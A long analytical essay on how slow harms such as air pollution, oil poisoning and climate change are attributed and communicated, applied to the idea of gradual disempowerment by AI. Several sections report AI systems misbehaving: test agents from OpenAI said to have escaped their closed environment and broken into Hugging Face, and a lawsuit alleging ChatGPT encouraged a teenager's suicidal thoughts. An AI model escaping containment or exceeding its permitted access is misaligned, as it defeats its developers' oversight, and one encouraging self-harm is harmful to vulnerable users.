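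The study does not show that telling people about the cause of a flood will make them support climate policy. Everyone answered at one point in time, and Cologna and colleagues point out that the causation may run the other way, with supporters of climate policy being readier to blame climate change for the weather. The wording of the survey item makes this more likely. Respondents rated how much climate change had increased the impact of droughts, heatwaves, wildfires, heavy rain, floods and storms in their country "over the past decades". Somebody who doubts that the climate is changing can hardly answer "very much", so the item partly measures belief in climate change. The researchers did not ask about that belief separately and could adjust for it only with national averages from another study.

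For heatwaves and tropical cyclones, exposure was more closely related to support among people who blamed climate change, as one would expect if an event persuades people only when they know its cause. For droughts, river floods and wildfires, exposure was less closely related to support among people who blamed climate change.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give all participants the same report of a recent flood, add an attribution estimate for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' support for climate policy some months later. Cologna and colleagues call for experiments on ways to communicate attribution.

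A change in public opinion might not change policy. The political scientist Sam Rowan reports, in a podcast summarised in the Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, that temperature shocks and natural disasters do not seem to lead to climate policy reforms at any level of government.

### Ella Kissi-Debrah

Courts sometimes have to link a slow harm to one person without anything like a climate model. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma who lived in the London borough of Lewisham, died of acute respiratory failure in February 2013. A first inquest in 2014 found that "something in the air" might have triggered it, but otherwise focused on her medical care, according to Chambers and Partners' *Landmark air pollution decision in the Ella Roberta Adoo Kissi-Debrah case*. Her mother, Rosamund, campaigned for a new inquest, and the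 High Court quashed the first one in May 2019 because of new evidence.

After a two-week second inquest, the coroner, Philip Barlow, found on 16 December 2020 that air pollution had made a "material contribution" to Ella's death. TransportXtra's *Coroner calls for law change following Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debra’s death* reports his finding that she had lived with levels of nitrogen dioxide and fine particles above World Health Organization guidelines, mainly because of traffic. He then sent a report on preventing future deaths to 14 bodies, including three government departments and the Mayor of London. She was the first person in the UK to have air pollution recorded as a cause of death, according to *Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah makes legal history* (2020), published by 5 Essex, the chambers of the barrister who represented the government.

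A material contribution is a different standard from an attributable fraction. The coroner did not have to estimate Ella's chance of dying had the air been clean. The pollution could have contributed to her death even if she might have died of asthma without it. A finding of material contribution is therefore easier to reach, but it gives less information about how much harm the pollution did.

The finding still depended on earlier work. Monitors had recorded London's air quality, an international body had set guideline levels, and medical researchers had studied for decades how these pollutants affect the lungs. The coroner could use this work to get from a statistical risk across a city to a cause of one child's death. Her name and her mother's campaign also drew attention to the case, separately from the evidence about the cause.

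### Two rounds of dial tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The consultancy Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time, so it could compare a script that relied on warnings with one that described the breach.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The scripts began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

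The July script based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of the breach, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

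This is a small qualitative study by a consultancy, and the published summary gives no scores or participant numbers. Engagious also changed several things at once. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which might have disarmed sceptics, and replaced one of the arguments about current harm. No group heard the new script without the breach, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the breach. The result is a good reason to run a randomised experiment, but any effect size estimated from it would be unreliable.

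The breach may also have changed people's beliefs without changing what they wanted governments to do. In July, participants already supported six proposed interventions, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general, which they distrusted in both rounds.

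The argument that Engagious replaced is closer to gradual harm. In July, "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because participants who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about children. In August, "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better, slightly more so with liberals. This may be because people can agree that AI is dehumanising society without admitting to any decline of their own. But "dehumanizing" is vague. One participant might have been thinking of chatbots that replace friends and another of a call centre with no staff, and neither was necessarily worried about losing political influence.

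### What the breach says about gradual disempowerment

The Hugging Face breach is direct evidence that AI agents can act outside the limits their developer set. This makes a sudden loss of control more plausible, though it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. The breach is much weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues argue could happen even if every system followed its instructions.

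A heatwave can stand for climate change because warming makes heatwaves more likely. The breach could stand for gradual disempowerment in the same way only if the loss of human influence made such breaches more likely. The two may be connected indirectly, since competition might push companies both to supervise their agents less closely and to replace their staff. Even with this common cause, a breach would not show that strikes or elections had become less effective. The connection is closer under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, since a series of breaches could be among the disruptions that weaken a society before it collapses.

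Using the breach to warn about gradual disempowerment could mislead people. In August, participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which machines turn on people. People with those films in mind will look for disobedient machines and may relax if a year passes without another breach. They will also favour remedies such as the kill switch, which is of little use once a ministry has no staff left to do the work by hand.

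### What p₀ would mean for a ministry

A better event for this purpose would be one that the loss of influence itself makes more likely. Suppose a ministry has automated most of its benefit decisions. It then closes the phone line on which claimants could reach an official, and ignores the protests that follow. A campaigner says that AI has eroded the ministry's accountability. In this case, p₁ is the probability that a ministry with this much automation would close the line and keep it closed despite protests, and p₀ is the probability that the same ministry would have done so in the same years without AI.

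Nobody has a model that can estimate that p₀. Climate models rest on physics, while a model of the ministry would have to predict how ministers, unions and voters would have behaved in a version of the country that never existed. The ministry's past is a poor substitute because budgets, laws and governments have changed too. As with deaths from heat, people adapt before researchers can collect a long record.

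The two assumptions behind the attributable fraction also look doubtful for AI. Researchers set the greenhouse gases in a climate model from outside, but a ministry chooses how much AI to buy. Budget cuts might lead it both to automate its decisions and to close the phone line, in which case removing the software would not reopen the line. Hannart and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a barometer, whose needle falls before it rains. Holding the needle still would not prevent the rain, because low pressure causes both.

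AI may also cause some harms while preventing others of the same kind. Suppose the software leads officials to miss 30 wrongful refusals they would otherwise have corrected, but flags 30 others they would have missed. The total number of uncorrected wrongful refusals is the same with and without the software, so the probability ratio is 1 and the attributable fraction is 0, even though 30 people lost a benefit because of the software and 30 others kept theirs.

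Researchers could estimate p₀ for a narrower claim if the ministry introduced the software in stages. It could install the software in a random half of its offices and leave the others unchanged for a year. If 1 per cent of wrongful refusals went uncorrected in the offices without the software and 5 per cent in those with it, the probability ratio would be 5 and the attributable fraction 0.8. Because the offices would be chosen at random, budget cuts could not explain the difference. Researchers would have to make the comparison before every office had switched.

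Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because all the offices answer to the same government. If that government came to depend less on its citizens' taxes and labour, it would have less reason to listen to claimants in both halves of the trial, and comparing the halves would not reveal the change.

A public inquiry could make a weaker claim, like the one in the Kissi-Debrah inquest. It could find that automation contributed materially to one disastrous refusal, for example because the official responsible had 72 seconds to read the file. That would give journalists an event with a cause, without requiring an estimate of p₀. But the coroner had air-quality records and medical research linking pollution to lung damage, and an inquiry into the ministry would have far less evidence. Its finding would also concern only a single refusal, and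 a ministry with badly overworked officials might still depend heavily on its citizens.

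## Witnesses and identified victims

An inquiry into a slow harm can also hear from people who watched it happen, and Nixon puts most of his hope in these witnesses. In *Slow Violence*, he argues that "writer-activists", authors who campaign alongside the communities they write about, can help people grasp threats too remote, small or slow for the senses. Some of these writers joined existing campaigns, while Ken Saro-Wiwa in Nigeria and Wangari Maathai in Kenya helped start theirs, as Nixon told Social Text.

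### Oil under Ogoniland

Saro-Wiwa belonged to the Ogoni, a people of about half a million in the oil-producing Niger Delta. He was already famous in Nigeria for a television comedy, *Basi and Company*, which had 30 million viewers. After his son died in 1992, he devoted himself to the Ogoni cause. *Pipe Dreams*, Nixon's 1996 essay on Saro-Wiwa's detention diary, describes how gas flares had fouled the air and oil had scarred the fields and poisoned the water where people fished. Oil companies and successive governments had taken $30 billion of oil from the area, but the Ogoni still had no hospital, electricity or piped water.

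Nixon calls what happened to the Ogoni "subterranean dispossession" because they kept nominal ownership of most of their land but lost much of what made it worth owning. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar for democracies, where people might keep the vote after it stops giving them much influence.

Saro-Wiwa thought that his writing had enabled the Ogoni to confront their tormentors. He also led a mass movement, so it is hard to say how much the writing contributed. The movement's clearest practical success came in 1993, when it drove Shell out of Ogoniland. On 10 November 1995 the military government hanged Saro-Wiwa and eight others on murder charges that Nixon calls trumped up. According to *The Nigerian Activist Whose Death Shamed Shell* (Doron and Falola, 2019), his death brought international attention to Shell and other oil companies. Nixon says in Wasafiri's *Craft Episode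 5 Transcript* (2022) that the execution turned an "internationally obscure activist" into a martyr and simplified his cause.

The world noticed the slow poisoning of the delta largely because of a sudden killing, and by then Shell had already left. Despite the attention, the water was still polluted in 2011, when the United Nations Environment Programme reported that families in one Ogoni community were drinking from wells with more than 900 times the recommended limit of benzene, which causes cancer. It said restoring the area could take 25 to 30 years.

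### Thirty million trees

Maathai addressed the loss of forests and topsoil, which made life harder for rural women in Kenya. *Environmental Justice and Women's Rights* (Nagel, 2014) describes how her Green Belt Movement recruited women to plant trees while also offering them ways to earn an income and education about their rights. About 100,000 people planted some 30 million trees. Soil washes away too gradually for most people to notice, but a row of seedlings on a bare hillside shows what used to grow there. Planting them also gives people a way to act on the loss. Nixon calls this "slow activism".

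Maathai won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2004, and her movement linked the forests to free expression and women's rights. Its effect on the soil is harder to judge, because a count of planted trees shows how many people took part but not how many trees survived or how much soil they held.

Nixon also chose writers who had become well known, which makes testimony look more powerful than it usually is. One of his own projects had willing witnesses and a skilled writer but hardly any audience. He interviewed American veterans who had fallen ill after serving near depleted-uranium weapons, and planned a book about them, but the interviews became only half a chapter. He told Wasafiri that he gave up the book in despair because no activist movement had formed around the problem and nobody was researching it properly.

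### Out of sight to whom?

The geographer Thom Davies objects that slow violence is often invisible only to outsiders. *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (Davies, 2019) draws its evidence from his fieldwork between 2016 and 2018 in Freetown, Louisiana, a settlement founded by former slaves. The area is about 95 per cent African American and lies on an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries.

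A woman Davies calls Daisy had lived there for seven decades and had 118 large storage tanks within two miles of her home. She told him that the air was sometimes so full of gas that she could hardly breathe, and that the grass no longer grew as green. Other residents described dying trees, vegetables that failed to sprout, and birds and frogs that had disappeared. Some showed him cracks around their doorframes, which they blamed on pile-driving and buried pipes. Davies admits that he often couldn't see these changes himself. He calls what the residents do "slow observation" and argues that the slowness of the harm gives them time to learn about it.

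This seems to conflict with the Twitter study by Moore and colleagues, in which people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures within a few years. But that study measured what people mentioned unprompted, whereas Davies asked long-standing residents about the past. Gardens may also help people notice change, because someone who plants the same vegetables every spring can compare each harvest with earlier ones. But people can remember the past as healthier than it was, and Davies had no records from the 1950s to check their memories against.

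Residents can report a change more reliably than they can identify its cause. One told Davies that everyone there knew someone with cancer, but about four in ten Americans are diagnosed with cancer in their lifetime, so people in almost any town could say the same. Davies describes the health effects as contested. Establishing them would take the kind of monitoring and medical research that the coroner had in the Kissi-Debrah case, and Nixon notes that poor communities are the least likely to get it.

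Davies concludes that residents have "arresting stories" and that slow violence persists because those stories do not count. In 2016 a university law clinic argued in writing to the state regulator that a proposed methanol plant near Freetown would disproportionately affect African Americans and so breach civil rights law. The plant still got its permits, so a more striking photograph might not have changed the decision.

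Nixon anticipated part of this objection. He writes in his introduction that conflicts over violence involve "who counts as a witness", and that poor communities often face well-funded efforts to cast doubt on what they report. But he proposes that writers, film-makers and digital activists mediate between these communities and the public. Davies would start from the residents' own accounts, since an outsider who simplifies and speeds them up may lose what the residents know.

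### Slow and fast as one system

Feminist geographers question the word "slow". Christian and Dowler (2019), in *Slow and Fast Violence*, point out that feminists had written about everyday violence long before Nixon, who largely overlooks their work. They argue that people tend to treat fast violence as public and political, and slow violence as private. For example, when a woman gets cancer after decades of exposure to scattered poisons, others treat it as a problem with her body and leave her to manage it. In their view, ideas about gender and race do as much as the passage of time to hide who is responsible.

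Christian and Dowler want to treat fast and slow violence as a "single complex", because each helps to produce the other. They cite the anthropologist Christen Smith, who argues that police violence kills black men quickly, with bullets and blows, and kills black women slowly, through its long-term effects. Police shootings already get news coverage, so linking the slower deaths to them can bring those deaths some of the same attention. Cahill and Pain (2019), in *Representing Slow Violence and Resistance*, ask "slow to whom?" and add that the public often sees neither the violence nor its victims.

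If these critics are right, better images alone won't make people act, because an audience can understand a picture and still not care about the person in it. The critics rely mostly on theory and fieldwork, but Fetzer and Garg's finding that foreign media give each death more attention when it happens in a closely connected country offers some support, although the study did not test gender or race. The kind of disaster also affected attention, so the critics have reason to doubt that images are enough, but not to dismiss images altogether.

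### One girl or three million children

Charities have long tried to overcome indifference to distant people by presenting one of them by name. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) report the best-known test of this approach in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on an American campus $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics, including one about more than three million hungry children in Malawi, gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story apparently made people less generous.

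The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to respond more to one named person than to a statistic about many. Later research has found it to be much weaker. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and how people responded. If responses follow a bell curve, someone who saw the named victim would respond more generously than someone who saw the statistic about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The effect was larger when the victim was a single poor child who was shown in a photograph and was not to blame for being in need.

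Even that small average may be too high. In *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same literature and found signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. They then ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people. Identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in donations, and the confidence interval reached only 0.3 per cent. Another preregistered replication, by Majumder, Tai and colleagues, also found no advantage for a single identified victim.

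The donations in the Maier study were hypothetical, and people may be more generous with imaginary money in every condition. But *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014) reports a Danish field experiment in which a charity mailed real appeals to 25,797 previous donors. The letter about one identified victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about many.

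Communicators should therefore not expect a name and a photograph alone to have much effect. But these experiments only compared two versions of an appeal, and a named person can be useful in ways they did not measure. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah's name mattered because an inquest examines a particular person's death, not London's air in general, and her mother could demand one.

### Early witnesses to AI

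The closest equivalents to the residents of Freetown may be the people whose work AI has already changed. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 per cent of translators and 26 per cent of illustrators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. Forty-three per cent of translators said it had reduced the value of their income. Fewer than 800 members responded, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Translators interviewed for the journalist Brian Merchant's 2025 series *AI Killed My Job* describe clients who now ask them to correct machine translations for much less than they used to earn for translating.

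These people know things that output figures don't measure, such as whether an editor still has time to argue about a sentence. But an audience can easily discount their accounts, because they have an obvious interest in keeping their work. Freetown's residents had the same problem, since some hoped for compensation.

Witnesses are harder to find among junior staff. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap appears only when somebody compares thousands of people. A graduate whom a firm didn't hire cannot testify that AI took her place, because she doesn't know why she was rejected and may not know that the job once existed.

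People who do worry about their jobs may see the worry as a private matter, much as Christian and Dowler would predict. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that focus-group participants cared deeply about AI and jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Respondents also described AI as something that happens to them. That feeling is closer to disempowerment than a lost commission is, though people have said much the same about globalisation and earlier machines.

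People subject to automated decisions are the best test of Davies's claim that testimony exists but doesn't count. From 2016, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt used an automated calculation, much cruder than modern AI, to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months could appear to have hidden income during the other six. Recipients protested publicly within months, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in a case brought by one recipient that her debt was unlawful. A royal commission later heard testimony from those affected and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

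For three years the recipients' stories counted for little, as Davies would expect. But a court and a public inquiry eventually took their side, and the government refunded the money. The case is strong evidence that automated decisions can harm people, and some evidence that citizens still had the means to stop such decisions.

Testimony about AI often conflates being harmed with losing the power to respond. A translator can truthfully say that she earns less than she did three years ago, but that is little evidence for the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues that people will lose the power to do anything about it. Hollywood's screenwriters could testify against that forecast, since they went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. If a similar strike failed in 2030 because the studios no longer needed writers, the strikers could testify that they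 had lost leverage.

A retired official might be the best witness to the changes at the ministry. She could say whether ministers used to worry about claimants' complaints, and when they stopped. Like Daisy, she would remember how things were before, and she would have less to gain than someone still defending a job. But her account would concern one ministry's past, and using it to warn about humanity's future would require a further argument.

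### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had become his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. In September his father testified before a United States Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI introduced parental controls.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a statement on the risk of extinction and an international summit. Searches rose only when stories of AI and suicide became prominent in late August 2025. In focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot from another company, Character.AI.

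There are reasons to doubt that this is a strong identifiable victim effect, though it looks like one. Setzer was also a named child with a photograph and a grieving mother, and newspapers around the world reported her lawsuit in October 2024, yet searches for regulation stayed near zero. The difference in August 2025 may have been ChatGPT's popularity, the conversations quoted in the Raine complaint, or the fact that a second death suggested a pattern. Parents were also worried before the Raine story broke. In a June 2025 survey, 52 per cent feared that their children would befriend an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public around such concerns, and their message tests also favoured children and jobs over extinction, but search trends don't measure what people did after searching.

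In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gives a rough idea of how many people might be at risk, but it doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, and some may have received good advice. Raine's case can't show how often chatbots harm users, and his fame may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge.

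If the allegations are true, what happened to Raine was a product failure with a known victim, a date and a company to sue. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could happen even if every product worked as intended. The two overlap a little, since a teenager who relies on a chatbot for his most important decisions has handed over some judgement of the kind that Sharma and colleagues studied. Parental controls and better crisis responses might have protected Raine, but they would not keep a government dependent on its citizens.

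Saro-Wiwa's execution was also a sudden death that drew attention to a slower harm. He had been campaigning against that harm when the government arrested him, so people who asked why he had died soon learned about the oil pollution. People who ask why Adam Raine died will learn about the danger chatbots pose to vulnerable teenagers, which is a good reason to make chatbots safer. But they will learn very little about whether a government ministry staffed by perfectly safe AI systems would still have to listen to them.

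## Stories and novels about slow harm

A novelist can invent a witness to a slow harm and place him where the harm is most visible, but finding a plot is harder. A conventional plot has somebody who acts, a turning point that can't be reversed, and an ending, and a slow harm may lack all three. For example, a rice farmer on a sinking coast has no villain to confront and no single season that changes everything, and the sea will keep rising after she dies.

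### What the realist novel leaves out

In March 1978 the Indian novelist Amitav Ghosh, then a student, was walking through Delhi when the city's first recorded tornado hit. In *The Great Derangement* (2016) he recalls often trying and failing to put it into a novel, because readers would have thought it contrived. Ghosh argues that the realist novel developed in the nineteenth century alongside the study of probability, and that novelists came to rely on everyday detail and distrust exceptional events. Writers who put freak weather into a serious novel therefore risk having critics dismiss it as science fiction.

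That argument is mostly about sudden events, and the daily changes in a slow harm are not improbable. Ghosh's other argument, about scale, applies better. Novels usually follow a few individuals in one place for a few years, while climate change involves whole populations over centuries. He cites John Updike's complaint that *Cities of Salt*, Abdelrahman Munif's novel about the arrival of American oil companies in a desert kingdom, dealt with people in the mass instead of following one person's moral adventure.

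The literary scholar Ursula Heise replied in a 2018 review that science fiction had long dealt with change on this scale, so Ghosh's problem arises mainly for critics who refuse to count it. Realist novels about climate change also have readers. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) surveyed people who had read at least one of 19 works of climate fiction. The most widely read was Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, set in present-day Tennessee. Ghosh names Kingsolver, Ian McEwan and T. C. Boyle among a handful of exceptions, but they wrote three of the four most-read books in the survey.

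Realist novelists have also described a slow loss of influence. Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's *The Leopard* (1958) follows a Sicilian prince whose class gives way to richer newcomers after 1860. Lampedusa jumps from 1862 to 1883 and then to 1910. These gaps partly solve the shifting-baseline problem, because the characters have had decades to get used to the change while the reader has just finished the earlier chapter. But few readers want the Sicilian aristocracy back. A novel can make people see and even mourn a loss of power without persuading them that anyone should have prevented it.

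### A narrator with a bent spine

Indra Sinha's *Animal's People* (2007) takes place almost twenty years after a gas leak in Khaufpur, a fictional version of Bhopal. The narrator was born a few days before the leak. When he was six he had a fever, and his spine bent until he could walk only on his hands and feet. Other children called him Animal, and he has kept the name. "I used to be human once," he begins, speaking into a tape recorder that a foreign journalist has left him. He complains that journalists only want to hear about "that night".

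Sinha shows delayed harm through Animal's body. The leak lasted one night, but the damage to his spine appeared years later. Because he lives with it throughout the book, Sinha can describe the aftermath without flashbacks or statistics. Animal is also funny, foul-mouthed and in love, and he acts on what he wants. The American company that owned the factory stays far away and repeatedly fails to appear in court.

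The dispute over causes is also part of the plot. When an American doctor opens a free clinic, the residents boycott it because they suspect that the company has sent her to collect evidence against their claims. She later offers Animal an operation that would straighten his back but might leave him unable to walk without help. On all fours he can run and climb, and he turns the operation down. His decision gives the novel an ending, although the poison is still in the ground and the court case is still pending.

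Parts of this solution would be hard to copy in a story about gradual disempowerment. Sinha can leave "that night" in the background because his readers know it happened, and everyone in Khaufpur knows which company to blame. His narrator's bent spine also makes the harm visible, whereas losing political leverage doesn't injure anyone's body.

### What readers say books did to them

Nixon admires Sinha's novel and devotes a chapter of *Slow Violence* to it, but close reading can't show how such books affect readers. Schneider-Mayerson told Literary Hub, for its article *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction*, that the belief that climate stories are part of the solution is "an empirical claim", and he has tested it in two ways.

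For the survey, Schneider-Mayerson recruited 161 American readers in 2016 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and asked them to describe how one of the 19 books had affected them. He also surveyed 205 randomly selected users of the site. Among the readers, 72 per cent worried about climate change at least "a fair amount", compared with 57 per cent of the random sample. Only 17 per cent of the readers called themselves conservative, compared with 30 per cent of the random sample. He thinks the most likely reason for the extra worry is that worried people chose the books, since the subject of most climate novels is clear from the back cover, though the books may have caused some of it.

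Most readers said the books had helped them imagine the future, and a few had learned something about slow harm in particular. One man wrote of Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* that a terrifying future need not be apocalyptic and could be "a slow loss of survival tools, basic needs, life, food and water". A court clerk from Tennessee said Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* had made him think about how small changes add up. But he had heard that the oceans warm by a degree each year, which would make ten degrees in ten years. The sea surface has in fact taken more than a century to warm by about one degree.

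The books seldom left readers hopeful. Only 26 per cent of readers' descriptions of how a book made them feel contained anything positive, and some readers felt helpless. Most conservative readers discounted what they had read, for example by calling it exaggerated. But 48 per cent of all respondents had talked about the book with friends or family, which may matter more than how they felt. In a 2016 survey that Schneider-Mayerson cites, 57 per cent of Americans who were interested in global warming said they rarely or never discussed it with the people close to them.

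Readers may be mistaken about what influenced them, and someone asked how a novel affected her may feel obliged to say that it did. An experiment avoids much of this problem by comparing the novel's readers with people who read something else.

### Two short stories, a month later

Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) report what they call the first experiment on climate fiction in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*. They recruited Americans from the middle of the range of opinion on climate change, labelled "Concerned" or "Cautious" in a Yale classification, and randomly assigned each a short story. One group read Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", which imagines a future of severe drought. Another read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realist story about passengers on an aeroplane. A control group read a story by David Foster Wallace.

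Both climate stories made readers more worried that global warming would harm them and future generations, and more likely to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson's own account, describes the effects as "small to medium in size" and says the two stories did about equally well. That is mildly encouraging for writers on slow harm, because it suggests a story can have an effect without depicting a ruined future. But the control group read an unrelated story, so the experiment can't show whether fiction persuades people better than a factual article of the same length.

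A month later, the researchers questioned the same people again and found no statistically significant effect. Some of the effect may have survived but been too small to detect, though a communicator shouldn't count on it. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* suggests that novels would have larger and longer-lasting effects than short stories. This is plausible, because readers spend many hours with a novel, but the experiment didn't test it. The article also suggests that people need to hear a message repeatedly from different sources, which fits what researchers know about persuasion in general.

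Persuasion may also be the wrong test. *Climate Change Literacy* (2024) objects to treating literature as a more pleasant way to deliver information or arouse sympathy, and argues that novels can improve how people understand climate change. Questions about worry would not measure that benefit. But the court clerk's arithmetic shows that researchers would also have to measure understanding before assuming it had improved.

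### Making a slow process sudden

*The Day After Tomorrow*, Roland Emmerich's 2004 disaster film, gets a plot out of climate change by speeding it up. Global warming shuts down an ocean current, a giant wave floods Manhattan, and an ice age begins almost at once. Emmerich said he wanted to raise awareness, and researchers in three countries studied the film's audience.

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) reports a survey of 1,118 cinemagoers in Germany, questioned immediately before and after the film. The share who thought a change in the global climate "very probable" fell from 41.8 to 25.7 per cent. More than half of those who had given that answer before the film were less certain after it. Most people who changed their minds moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought it improbable rose by just over two percentage points. The researchers reached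 101 people by telephone about four weeks later, and this group still thought climate change less probable than they had before the film.

Reusswig and colleagues suspect that the film clashed with what viewers already believed. Viewers expected slow warming in distant places, saw a sudden freeze in New York, and became less sure about climate change as a whole. The researchers call this explanation speculative. They had no control group, so answering the same questions twice in an evening may also have affected people's answers. After the film, 82 per cent took its main message to be that people should save the climate to avoid a disaster, so it did not make them fatalistic.

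*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a British survey of 301 filmgoers in Norwich, found a similar split between worry and belief. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, a little under a quarter of the typical spread of answers. But viewers thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes (down from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale). Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, so the film may have made viewers more uneasy about the environment in general.

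Eleven of the Norwich viewers joined discussion groups a month later. One complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and another said her feelings had faded as daily life took over. A third compared the film to a zombie film that had left him wondering for a month how he would protect his family.

The American results look much better for the film. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, an essay about his national surveys, Leiserowitz reports that 83 per cent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not. He adjusted for demographic and political differences, but people who choose to see a film about climate change may differ from other people in ways the surveys didn't measure. The German and British researchers avoided that problem by comparing the same viewers before and after. American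 viewers were also more likely than Americans who had not seen the film to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age, so the film seems to have taught some people bad science.

Emmerich's film *The Day After Tomorrow* reached people whom the novelists had missed. In Norwich, 74 per cent of viewers said they came because they liked the trailer, and only 5 per cent mentioned an interest in climate or environmental films. Leiserowitz estimates that a tenth of Americans saw the film. A writer on gradual disempowerment could reach a similar audience by adding a robot uprising, but people who later decided that the uprising was absurd might discount the slow process too.

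If the German explanation is right, stories about gradual AI harm face the opposite problem. German viewers expected a slow change and saw a fast one. Many people already picture AI risk as a fast event, like the participants in the dial tests who brought up *The Terminator*, so they may not recognize a story about slow harm as a story about AI risk.

### Listeners who change the subject

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has noticed something like this, which he calls a flinch, in conversations about the paper over a year and a half. He describes intelligent people who follow the argument that AI could make workers less important to the economy, but switch to a more familiar AI risk before reaching the argument's consequences for the state or culture. Others get absorbed in a detail, such as whether machines will ever outcompete people at giving massages.

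Kulveit also describes a "shell game" in which listeners keep moving the hard part of the problem to another institution. When told that people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they answer that democratic culture will restrain it, and if culture looks vulnerable too, they return to economics or government. Kulveit thinks each answer is reasonable by itself, but says they all overlook that the same declining need for people would weaken every institution at once.

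Kulveit presents these as personal impressions and admits that he doesn't really know what is going on. They come mostly from conversations with people who already think about AI, and he is not the best judge of why listeners resist his own argument. Somebody who says that the state will redistribute may have thought about Norway and still disagree with him. But one alignment researcher who read Kulveit's account, though not the original paper, recognised an impulse to dismiss such worries so as to carry on with technical work that had clearer next steps.

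One of Kulveit's co-authors is more optimistic about audiences. About a year after the paper appeared, this co-author wrote that gradual disempowerment tends to resonate more with people outside AI safety circles than rogue AI does, and listed ten ways to explain it. The table lists these explanations and the force responsible in each.

| Framing | What drives the loss of influence |
|---|---|
| AI is replacing people | Companies that aim to automate all human labour |
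| Institutions don't care about people for their own sake | The pursuit of profit, growth or national security |
| Capitalism | An economic system that treats people as disposable |
| The "meta-crisis" | Poor collective decision-making behind many separate crises |
| Measurement | Information technology that favours whatever can be counted |
| Evolution | Selection in favour of those who hand over most to AI |
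| Delegation without limit | Pressure to use AI even when nobody trusts it |
| "Moloch" | Competition that turns means, such as money, into ends |
| A spectrum with rogue AI | People handing over power, sometimes through recklessness |
| Deskilling | People losing abilities because they rely on AI |

The claim about resonance is a speaker's impression, without counts or a comparison group. It fits the message tests in which messages about jobs and children did better than those about extinction, but people might also like these framings for reasons that have little to do with the hypothesis. For example, a listener who already blames capitalism for most problems will readily blame it for disempowerment too, and may never consider that a government without capitalists could also stop needing its citizens. The co-author makes this point about communist states.

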